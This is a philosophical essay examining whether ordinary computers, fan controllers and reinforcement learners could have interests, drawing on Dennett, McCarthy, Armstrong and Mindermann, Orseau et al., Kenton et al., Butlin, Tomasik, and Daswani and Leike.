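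Treating the operating system as the thing with interests would explain why corrupted files are bad, but it would also raise questions about copies, since the same operating system runs on millions of machines. If the owner's laptop breaks and she restores a backup to a new one, the operating system there may be the old one or a replacement, and its functions are the same either way. Choosing a running program would be stranger still. Someone who closes her word processor every evening would end one thing with interests and create another the next morning, even though the program's file stayed on the disk throughout.

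Living things raise a similar problem. Moosavi objects that Basl's reasoning would give interests to a heart as well as to the animal around it. Basl tries to avoid this in his 2019 definition by counting only selection among whole organisms. Treating the animal as the thing with interests is reasonable because its organs need one another to stay alive. A laptop's parts do not depend on one another like this, since a memory module works equally well in another machine. One company designs the hardware, another often writes the operating system, and the owner adds programs that neither company had heard of. Her use of them together is a good reason to call them one computer. But if her use unites them, it is harder to argue that the computer has a good independent of her.

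### The million trees

Basl's view that people may recycle their computers rests partly on how rarely human interests conflict with a machine's ends. An owner who uses a machine as its designer intended usually promotes its ends too, although a driver who brakes too sharply wears out the brakes while using them for their proper purpose. Basl argues that psychological interests take precedence when conflicts do arise, and begins with a woman who makes herself infertile because she does not want children. This frustrates the ends of her reproductive organs, but most people think that she may do it. Both sets of interests are hers, however, and people may do many things to their own bodies that they may not do to anyone else's. The example therefore offers little support for a claim about what an owner may do to a separate thing with a good of its own.

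The case of the million trees avoids this problem. Basl imagines that biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them, with no harmful side effects. He thinks the experiment would be permissible, although it would frustrate an enormous number of teleo interests to satisfy human curiosity. If the interests of a million trees do not outweigh that curiosity, any interests a laptop has are unlikely to outweigh its owner's wish for a new one.

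A committed biocentrist would say the experiment is wrong. Basl expects this reply and concedes that he may be begging the question, but he thinks every thought experiment on the subject would do the same. He also limits his claim to legitimate human interests, which leaves out the wanton destruction of trees or computers. He says such destruction is usually wrong for several reasons other than the interests of the trees or computers, so it is hard to tell whether those interests also contribute to its being wrong.

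Moosavi objects that Basl never explains why even a weak human whim should take precedence over a machine's interests. In his 2019 book, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down her remaining machines before she dies, and judges that she has no duty to leave them running. Moosavi agrees, but points out that this might be because the machines have interests that don't count or because they have no interests at all. Somebody who doubts that trees have interests can say the same about the million trees.

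### Machines and oak trees

Scheessele is more favourable to the comparison with plants, and gives some machines about as much moral status as trees. He ranks things in a pyramid with four levels. Moral agents, such as normal adult humans, are at the top, followed by sentient beings, then things that have a good of their own, and finally things whose moral status is minimal or negligible. He puts current AI systems on the third level, along with an oak in his garden.

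To support this, Scheessele describes an experiment in which Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz programmed a small robot to refuse orders that might cause it needless damage. The robot sat down when told to, but when told to walk off the edge of a table, it refused until a researcher coaxed it into his arms. Scheessele infers that remaining intact is one of the robot's ends, because the researchers deliberately gave it rules for refusing such orders. By the same reasoning, a laptop that switches itself off before it overheats has that end too. He allows that even some machines without AI may have a good of their own.

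Scheessele would still not ask anyone to give an ordinary laptop moral consideration. He proposes that people have meaningful obligations only to AI systems with "functional morality", which behave as if they had moral duties. He thinks people should owe even those systems no more than they owe trees. If a lifeboat had one place left, he would give it to a person or a family pet rather than a machine.

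The requirement of functional morality is hard to reconcile with the comparison to trees. An oak does not behave as if it had duties, so if people owe it anything, they owe it for some other reason. If that reason is that the oak has a good of its own, a laptop with the same kind of good would seem to have an equal claim. Scheessele could exclude the laptop by adopting Moosavi's view that an artefact's functions benefit only the people it serves, but he would then have to exclude Briggs and Scheutz's robot too, because they wanted it intact for their own purposes.

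## Describing a computer as if it had goals

Scheessele worked out a robot's goals from the rules researchers had given it. People also attribute goals to machines without knowing anything about how they were built, because this helps predict what the machines will do. If such a description works well enough, perhaps the machine really has those goals and is better or worse off depending on whether it achieves them. An ordinary computer could then have interests even if it feels nothing.

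### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of nature to the state of the circuits. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be too long to be practical, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. Someone who takes the *design stance* predicts the move from the program's instructions, assuming that every part works properly. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* assumes that the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as winning pieces and giving checkmate, and works out the most rational move.

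Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player. A conventional chess program with no learned model can run on an ordinary computer, but it comes closer than most programs to forming plans.

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that a chess computer really wants to win. He called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He added that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer works whether or not it is conscious or a moral agent.

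If interests depended on the stance somebody took, the computer would gain an interest in keeping its rook when a chess opponent sat down, and would lose that interest when a repairer opened the case. Dennett (1981) avoids this problem in *True Believers* by arguing that a thing is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if people can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Whether this strategy would work on a computer is an objective matter, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone is using the strategy at the time.

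The strategy works on a surprising range of things. Dennett's examples include clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Few people would infer from this that lightning has an interest in reaching the ground. Dennett could answer that the electrician's description lets us predict only one kind of event, whereas attributing desires to a person lets us predict thousands of kinds. But a fan controller is much more like lightning in this respect than like a person.

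Dennett's method for choosing which desires to attribute to a system creates a further difficulty for deriving interests from them. The predictor attributes the desires the system ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival, food and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it. She can start from what an animal needs to survive and reproduce, but for a laptop she has to start from what the machine is for. The goals she attributes to the laptop will then repeat the purposes of its makers and users, which leaves open Moosavi's question about who benefits from those purposes.

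### McCarthy on thermostats and shared computers

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) applied a similar idea to the kind of software that an ordinary computer runs. He thought that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

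McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He attributed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not attribute beliefs to it about other things, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy admitted that engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without attributing beliefs or goals to them, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

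His example of a *time-sharing system* is closer to a modern laptop. These systems divided one large computer's time among many users, much as a scheduler divides a laptop's time among programs. If one user's program never gets a turn, the system may believe that he doesn't want one, that he has just had one, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs something unavailable. McCarthy pointed out that a person can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

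Even a programmer who has a program's complete instructions may find such descriptions useful. She usually can't observe the program's exact state, and a full simulation might be far too slow. The program's designers probably also thought in terms of what it "knows", so she may find an error more easily by looking for a false belief.

These are good reasons for describing computers in this way, but they only weakly support the claim that computers have interests. McCarthy deliberately attributed mental qualities one at a time, without assuming that a machine with one of them has the others. A system that "believes" a quota is exhausted stores a record of the quota and acts on it, but the description doesn't imply that it likes or dislikes anything. McCarthy also wrote that people might one day be able to make machines with rights, and probably shouldn't, so he evidently did not think that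 the thermostat's goal already gave it rights.

McCarthy remarked in a note that it is hard to attribute beliefs or goals to a car, and perhaps also to a computer's basic hardware without its programs. This fits badly with the idea that a computer's good lies in the condition of its hardware, because the beliefs and goals he found it useful to attribute belong to the software.

Millin (2020), in *Robot Rights, an Approach Appealing to Animal Rights Theory*, connects the intentional stance with interests. The thesis concerns fictional robots in stories by Isaac Asimov, including Andrew, who spends his life trying to become a person. Millin argues that if people can successfully take the intentional stance towards such a robot, they have good reason, though not proof, to assume that it has preferences. Millin counts as interests only the preferences whose satisfaction contributes to the robot's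 welfare. A laptop's behaviour leaves much less for the stance to explain than Andrew's creative work and demands for recognition do. Even on Millin's account, successfully predicting a laptop's behaviour this way would not be enough to show that it has interests, because whether anything contributes to a laptop's welfare is itself in dispute.

### A goal for every behaviour

Every behaviour fits some goal, so a description in terms of goals must do more than fit what the computer does. We can construct such a goal by listing what the computer does in each situation and defining a function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to every other action. The computer always gets the highest possible score, so it behaves exactly as it would if its only goal were to maximise this function.

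A laptop fan that starts at 60 degrees maximises a function that assigns 1 to starting at that temperature and 0 to staying off. If dust jams the fan so that it never turns, it maximises a different function, which assigns 1 to staying still. A stone likewise maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying where it is.

These functions cannot be a source of interests, because somebody constructs them from whatever the machine does, so the machine can never score badly on them. They are also useless for prediction, since nobody can write one down without already knowing how the machine will behave.

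Dennett's *Real Patterns* compares two abstract points. Physicists have good reason to take an object's centre of gravity seriously because it is so useful. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that can be inscribed around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but is uninformative. "The fan wants the processor cool" is more like a centre of gravity than "the fan wants to do whatever it does", because only the first description allows someone to predict that the fan will run during a demanding game.

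### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. The paper concerns AI systems that try to learn what people want by observing them. People make systematic mistakes, so such a system has to infer a *reward function* and a *planner* at once. The reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner represents how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias and lapse.

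Many pairs of a reward function and a planner produce the same behaviour. In fact, any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Three explanations of the laptop's fan controller illustrate the problem:

- It wants a cool processor and chooses the best action.
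- It wants a hot processor and always chooses the worst action.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

All three predict that the fan will start at 60 degrees, and watching the fan for longer will not help to choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. The third is close to the simplest possible, because any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, and "it wants nothing and does this" adds almost nothing to that.

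The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, one that can express steps such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. Otherwise, somebody could rig the language by giving a favourite explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept for a human being is more complex than the strange ones, because it must specify the exact strength of each of the person's biases. If so, preferring simpler explanations would favour the wrong one. They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are likely, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

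McCarthy expected radically different but equally good ascriptions of belief to be rare. He compared the task to breaking a code, where people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. The fan controller that wants heat and always fails seems to be a counterexample, although a fan controller is so simple that it corresponds to a very short message. One of McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription also rules out this description, because it requires that a machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. This is an assumption about rationality of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, and anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance makes one too.

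The result is less troubling for a fan than for a person. Concluding that a woman wants nothing and merely follows a rule would be absurd, but an engineer would describe the fan's controller in exactly that way.

### Oesterheld's probabilities of goals

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to attribute preferences to any physical object without first deciding which objects are agents. He works with *cellular automata*, simple model worlds made of cells that change state according to fixed rules. For each object and each possible goal, he uses Bayes' theorem:

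P(goal given object) = P(object given goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(object)

The first term on the right is the probability that a roughly rational being with this goal would have chosen to put this object there. It is high if the object serves the goal well and few other objects would serve it equally well. Almost any object increases disorder, for example, so the fact that a laptop does so is poor evidence that disorder is its goal. The second term, the *prior*, is how plausible the goal is before anyone considers the object. Oesterheld suggests giving complicated goals a low prior, which counts against goals tailored to fit the object.

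Oesterheld then defines an object's welfare as the average of how well the world satisfies each possible goal, weighted by each goal's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal of a cool processor gets a probability of 0.3 for a fan controller, and that this goal scores 1 if the processor is cool and 0 if it is hot. The remaining 0.7 goes to a "don't care" function, which gives the same score whatever happens. Cooling the processor then raises the controller's welfare by 0.3. Oesterheld expects meaningless objects to get high probabilities only for "don't care" functions, so they don't affect the calculation.

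This is better than requiring only that a goal fit the object's behavior, because the goal must also explain why the object is as it is. But the penalty for complexity is less useful for very simple machines, because a complete description of what they do is already short. For a fan controller, "it wants to start the fan at 60 degrees" is hardly more complicated than "it wants a cool processor".

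A more serious problem with applying this method to a laptop is that Oesterheld treats "this is the object's goal" as equivalent to "this was the goal of a being that chose the object". For most objects that being is imaginary, but real engineers chose the parts of a laptop, and they wanted to make a machine that people would buy. If the method works well, it will identify the engineers' goals. A philosopher who thinks that maintaining a laptop benefits only its owner could accept every probability in the calculation and still deny that any of the resulting welfare is the laptop's.

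Oesterheld says that an object's "true intentions" do not really exist, since a physical world contains only the object itself, and that the priors are ultimately subjective. Nobody can compute the full sum, which covers every possible object and every computable goal. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum. For a laptop, it would include the fan controller, the scheduler, the machine as a whole, and the machine together with half the desk.

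### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare explanations of a system's behavior that mention goals with explanations that do not. They describe a *device* by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by a goal it pursues more or less competently. They give each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' theorem to calculate which better predicts what the system does.

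One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as a device that chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it, or as an agent that headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of "device". When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to one in favour of "agent". A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still came out as an agent.

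The most relevant case for a laptop is a triangle that followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues say that an observer might be tempted to think it wanted to avoid walls, but the appearance of agency fades once somebody states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation strongly favoured "device". The comparison was slightly unfair, however, because the only goals the researchers allowed were the four balloons, so avoiding walls was not considered as a goal.

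The method also compares only two explanations, so it can give one a high probability even when both are poor. For example, it gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 0.92 probability of being a device, although no rule predicted the triangle's moves well.

The same reasoning can be applied to a laptop's fan. Suppose an observer records whether the fan is on or off at ten successive steps. One hypothesis is that the fan follows a fixed rule, starting at 60 degrees and stopping at 50. It gives each observed action a probability of 0.99, to allow for a faulty sensor. The other hypothesis is that the controller wants to keep the processor cool without wasting power. This is vaguer about when the fan should start, so it gives each observed action a probability of 0.9.

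The probability of all ten actions is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, under the rule, and about 0.349 under the goal. With equal priors, the probability of the rule is 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.349), or about 0.72. Two observers who began with opposite opinions could each see these ten actions and still think they were probably right. One who began 90 per cent sure that the controller had a goal would end with a probability of about 0.78 for the goal, and one who began 90 per cent sure of the rule would end with about 0.96 for the rule.

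More evidence would lead the observers to agree. After a hundred steps with the same probabilities, even the observer who favoured the goal would give the rule a probability of more than 0.999. But a supporter of the goal could make it more precise by saying that the controller wants to keep the temperature between 50 and 60 degrees while switching the fan as seldom as possible. This hypothesis predicts the same actions as the rule, so no amount of ordinary observation will favour one over the other, and an observer's preference will depend entirely on their priors. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the thermostat, which they place on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

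An unusual situation, such as a fan that blows hot air inwards, can be more informative. A controller that wanted a cool processor, and could tell what the fan was doing, would leave the fan off. The laptop's controller would start it anyway, as the rule predicts. Systems that adapt when their actions have new effects would do better on this test.

Even a high probability for the goal would not show that the controller has an interest in cooling. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective because these depend on the observer's background knowledge and biases. The calculation compares how well the descriptions predict, so someone who thinks interests require feeling could accept the result without changing her mind.

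### Goals attributed to people

A defender of the computer's interests can reply that observers also attribute goals to people. A woman's friends work out what she wants from what she says and does, and they too rely on assumptions about how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is itself about human beings, and nobody concludes from it that human beings have no interests. The reply correctly shows that critics cannot dismiss a computer's goals just because observers have to make assumptions to identify them, but it gives no reason to think that the computer has any.

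Critics can answer that a better mechanical explanation replaces talk of goals in a computer but not in a person. Someone who learns the fan controller's rule can predict everything it does, including when it makes the processor hotter, so the supposed desire for a cool processor has nothing left to explain. A passage in Dennett's *The intentional stance* suggests why people are different. He imagines Martians who can predict the whole human future from physics without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. He argues that they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. A woman determined to get to a wedding, for instance, may take a train, a taxi or a lift from a cousin. These journeys have little in common physically, but her wish to be there explains all of them.

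This answer works well for the fan but less well for larger programs. McCarthy observed that thermostats can have the same simple beliefs even if they measure and represent temperature differently. A description in terms of goals therefore captures something that a mechanical description of any single thermostat leaves out. A programmer who has read every instruction in a chess program may still need to think about what it is trying to do to see why it moved its rook. AlphaGo's policy network, which learned to play the board game Go, is an extreme case. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. If such patterns are what make a goal real, a person differs from a chess program only in degree.

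People who think that interests require feeling can point to a difference in kind between a thirsty woman and the chess program. Even if a complete account of her nerve cells explained why she reaches for a glass, she would still be thirsty, and drinking would still be a relief. Her interest in water does not depend on whether "she wants a drink" is the most convenient way to predict what she does. If an engineer found a quicker way to predict the program's moves than by assuming it wants to win, it is hard to say what reason would remain for thinking that losing a rook was bad for it.

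Dennett would reject this contrast, because he thinks that being predictable in the right way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. On his view, a chess program may literally want to win. Someone who also thinks that satisfying a desire is good even for a thing that feels nothing could conclude that winning is good for the program. But a programmer could make the program search just as thoroughly for ways to lose by reversing the sign of the scores it gives to positions. Anyone who reasoned this way would then have to say that the edit had made losing good for the program.

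## What learning from reward adds

The chess program plays to win or to lose depending on scores that a programmer wrote. Other programs learn their scores by trying actions and recording how well they turn out. Tomasik concedes that ordinary software does not learn in this way. Several writers think such learning can give a system goals, and two have defined a kind of happiness for it. If they are right, an ordinary computer lacks a source of goals that quite a simple learning program has.

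### One update and a rewired fan

*Reinforcement learning* is learning how to act from the results of one's actions. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describe it as the problem facing an agent that learns by trial and error in a changing environment. They warn that psychologists use the word "reinforcement" differently. After each action, the program receives a number called the *reward*. A simple learner keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every attempt:

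new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the reward received and the reward the learner estimated. Each update removes a tenth of that gap. Suppose an action starts with a value of 0 and brings a reward of 1 every time. Its value rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and is about 0.96 after thirty attempts.

Suppose a laptop has a fan controller of this kind. Whenever the processor reaches 60 degrees, the controller either starts the fan or leaves it off. It gets a reward of 1 if the processor is cooler a minute later and 0 otherwise. Starting the fan nearly always works, so its value is close to 1. Leaving the fan off works about three times in ten, when a demanding program finishes, so its value stays around 0.3. The controller usually takes the action with the higher value and occasionally tries the other.

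Suppose someone rewires the fan so that it heats the machine. A controller with a fixed rule keeps starting the fan at 60 degrees and makes the laptop hotter each time. The learner also starts the fan at first, but its reward is now 0, so the value of starting the fan falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. After about twelve failures the value drops below 0.3, and the learner begins to leave the fan off.

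Here the reward follows within a minute. In many tasks it comes only at the end of a long series of actions, so the learner has to work out which of the earlier ones helped. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a short program that learns to walk home along a pavement with ten positions. Only the last position, home, brings a reward. When the program updates the value of a step, it adds the step's reward to a slightly reduced estimate of the later reward from the next position. The step just before home gains value first, then the step before that, and so on. The program's first trip took 109 steps and its tenth took nine, the fewest possible.

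Tomasik's laptop ran the program at about 18,000 updates a second, so a computer needs no special hardware to learn from reward. However, a laptop running this program would no longer be an ordinary computer in the sense used here.

### Ranking actions and ranking outcomes

The fan learner ranks starting the fan above leaving it off, using two stored numbers that nobody typed in. An ordinary computer's scheduler also ranks programs by numbers that nobody typed in, since a program's priority can rise the longer it waits. If storing such a ranking were enough to make some outcomes better than others by the machine's own standard, and so to give the machine interests, an ordinary computer would already have them.

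Unlike the scheduler's ranking, the learner's depends on how well its earlier choices turned out. But it learns only how to rank actions. The engineers had already ranked the outcomes, with a cool processor above a hot one, when they wrote the rule for giving rewards. The learner's own states determine which means it uses, but not the goal those means serve. A dog also starts with some likes and dislikes it did not learn, such as a dislike of pain, but pain is bad for the dog because of how it feels.

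### Adapting to the effects of actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

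They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but it slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.7 if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 0.3 if it chooses left. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start choosing left. The experimenters can work out which events are the mouse's decisions, and what those decisions are for, by changing the ice and the cheese separately and recording when the mouse changes its habits.

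This test has an advantage over calculating whether treating a system as an agent or as a device better predicts what it does, because the test also covers what the system would do in other circumstances. In the fan example, the fixed rule and the learner may behave almost identically until somebody rewires the fan.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat much like the fixed fan rule. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, a laptop's fan controller is part of an agent only if we include its engineers. The engineers do the adapting, so any interests that depend on adapting seem to be theirs.

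Whether the test finds an agent thus depends on what the observer includes in the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame. If that is right, agency is an awkward basis for interests, because people do not usually think that whether heat is bad for a thing depends on where an observer draws the boundary.

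Even when a system clearly adapts, this does not show who benefits. Kenton and colleagues count the firm as an agent, but Feinberg thought that a firm's interests belong to its members. The fan learner might similarly adapt for the benefit of the laptop's owner. Someone who thinks that a machine's functions benefit only its users can therefore accept that the test separates the learner from the fixed rule without granting either of them an interest.

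### Functions that come from a system's own history

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in control. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions using a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. An internal state of the system goes together with some feature of the environment. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when there are red pellets in front of it.
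2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state. The bird learns to peck.
3. The system learns this partly because the state goes together with the feature. The bird learns to peck in that state because the state usually occurs when there is something good to eat.

According to Dretske, the visual state then represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents. This resembles the selected-effect account of function, because past success explains why the state makes the bird peck. But the state acquired its role during the bird's own life, not over generations of ancestors.

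An ordinary fan controller satisfies only the first condition. Its sensor reading varies with temperature, but the reading starts the fan because engineers connected the two. A system that learned for itself at which temperatures the fan helps would satisfy all three.

Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or design could also make it. Butlin replies that without the requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. He suggests adding that agents must be *autonomous*, meaning partly independent of what their designers knew, and then grants Dretske the learning requirement without fully defending it. The missing defence matters because this requirement is what excludes an ordinary computer, and a reader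 who already thinks that a thermostat is an agent has little reason to accept it.

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions include too much. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training it receives the correct label for each picture, and a procedure adjusts its internal connections to make that label more likely next time. A certain pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and it comes to produce the answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it performs a function without pursuing any goal.

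Butlin distinguishes AlexNet from a reinforcement learner by how each learns. AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next, and the feedback includes the right answer each time. A reinforcement learner's actions change its situation, and to do well it often has to reach situations where better rewards are available. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must learn to act in certain ways because of what those actions make possible later. On his account, learning can give functions to the parts of many systems, but a whole system has a goal only if it learned from how its actions lead to further situations and rewards.

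The fan learner described above passes the test in *Discovering Agents* but would probably fail this one, because it learns only from the reward that follows each action within a minute. Butlin denies that programs for choosing among several gambling machines are generally agents, because they learn which machine pays best but never have to reach a better position first. To qualify, the fan learner would have to do something like run the fan early, even though this uses more power at first, because a cooler processor will handle the load better when a game starts. It could learn this with the update in Tomasik's walking program, which passes value back from later positions to earlier ones.

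### Tomasik's case for reward learners

Tomasik thinks that learning from reward also brings a small claim to moral consideration. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues in four steps:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to well-being a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement learning programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal minds.
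3. These operations matter to how well things go for the animal or program.
4. Programs that learn from reward therefore deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

The evidence for the second step is better than for most of Tomasik's parallels between brains and laptops. Bursts of the brain chemical dopamine closely match the prediction errors in reinforcement learning. After training, dopamine rises when a cue predicts a reward, not when the animal consumes the reward, as it should if dopamine signals that things have turned out better than expected. The parallel is more than shared terminology, because the same equation describes the program and, at least approximately, part of the brain.

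The third step is harder to establish, and Tomasik gives some of the reasons. Scientists distinguish learning from *liking* and *wanting*, and changing an animal's dopamine often changes how much it wants a reward without changing how much it seems to like it. In people, the pleasure of food comes mainly from eating it, not from the prediction error. Tomasik guesses that liking is closer to the reward itself, after the brain has broadcast it to many other systems. The fan learner, by contrast, uses its reward in only one line of arithmetic. The best evidence that programs resemble animals therefore concerns learning, which may not be the part of the process that feels good or bad.

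Tomasik thinks present programs matter very little. He suggests that a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 nerve cells, might matter thousands of times more per update than a learning program, though he admits he made this number up. Because a computer performs updates so much faster, he thinks the learning programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He says people who believe a thing is either sentient or not should give reward learners some small probability of being sentient, which can replace the small degree of sentience he gives them.

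It is also unclear whether a simple learner's life would be good or bad. Engineers have trained programs to balance a pole by giving a reward of 0 until the pole falls and then −1. If they added 10 to every reward, all the rewards would be positive, and a program that runs for a fixed time would behave exactly as before. Tomasik finds it absurd that adding 10 could turn suffering into happiness. He considers whether the difference between the two lies in avoiding things versus seeking them, but notes that seeking a balanced pole is hard to distinguish from avoiding a fallen one.

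### A formula for happiness

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same point about adding a constant to argue that a learner's happiness cannot simply be its reward. They identify reward with pleasure and define happiness at a given moment as

r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V̂(h) is the total future reward the learner expected beforehand, and V̂(h′) is what it expects now. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner's happiness is its prediction error, so it is happy if the result is positive and unhappy if it is negative. If engineers add a constant to every reward, the learner's estimates will eventually adjust and the constant will cancel out.

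Daswani and Leike give the example of Mary, who gets a free drink on a plane just before she hears that the engines have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she had expected a future worth 50, the drink is worth 1, she now expects a future worth 5, and γ is 0.9. Her happiness is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 50, or −44.5, because the bad news far outweighs her enjoyment of the drink.

For the fan learner, which ignores later rewards, the formula reduces to the reward minus the old value. As the learner discovers that the fan works, its happiness is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. Once it knows this, its happiness is close to zero, although the processor is as cool as ever. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that a learner that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. They compare this to the way people seem to return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery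 or having a serious accident.

The result makes the formula a doubtful measure of welfare. An engineer could make the fan learner happy every morning by erasing what it had learned overnight, so that each success was a surprise again. Few people would call that a benefit to the learner. But low expectations do not always help. Daswani and Leike describe a learner that expects so little of an untried option that it never discovers how good the option is.

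The researchers also compared the formula with data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people played gambling games and reported how happy they were. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for a model that only added up the rewards. They call this analysis inconclusive because players expected rewards close to zero, which made the two models hard to tell apart.

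Daswani and Leike set aside the question of whether anything feels this happiness. Their definition still does not apply to an ordinary computer. They define an agent as a way of choosing actions together with a way of estimating future reward. A fan controller chooses actions but does not estimate future reward. Its limit of 60 degrees is not an expectation, since the controller does not predict that the processor will reach 60 and records no prediction error when it does. The controller also receives no reward. An observer could award it 1 whenever the processor was cool, but the number would exist only in the observer's notes. The controller's happiness is therefore undefined, rather than zero as it would be for a learner with a perfect model of its world.

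### Who chooses the reward

Engineers decide what a learner is rewarded for. If they gave the fan learner a reward of 1 for a hotter processor and 0 for a cooler one, it would learn to overheat the laptop, much as reversing a sign makes the chess program try to lose. The objection that a machine's ends are derivative therefore applies to learners too.

Learning from reward answers part of the objection. The learner can discover that the fan now heats the processor, which its engineers may not have known, but it can't discover that a cool processor isn't worth having. Autonomy in Butlin's sense is independence from what the designers knew, so a system can have it and still depend completely on what they wanted.

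Someone who thinks the learner has interests can reply that natural selection determined what animals find rewarding, yet water is still good for the dog and not only for natural selection. But natural selection has no purposes that the dog's drinking could serve, whereas the engineers wanted a laptop that people would buy, and the learner's success directly serves that purpose. The dog's interest in water could also rest on its thirst, even if natural selection produced that feeling.

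### When a learner stops learning

Engineers often train a system and then freeze it, so that it keeps acting but no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen system is generally not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. They regard the training process as the agent. Butlin disagrees, arguing that whether an output counts as an action depends on how it came about, so a system that learned in the right way is still an agent after it stops learning. He accepts that a second system, trained only to copy the first one's behaviour from examples, would not be an agent even if the two behaved identically.

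Suppose an engineer writes a rule that starts one laptop's fan at 60 degrees. In a second laptop, a learner that takes account of later rewards arrives at the same rule, and the engineer then turns off further learning. Both laptops now run identical instructions. On Butlin's account, only the second controller has a goal. That may be the right way to classify agents, just as a heart's function may depend on its ancestry, but it is hard to believe that heat is bad for the second laptop and not for the first. Butlin offers his account as a theory of agency and does not claim that it settles what is good or bad for a thing.

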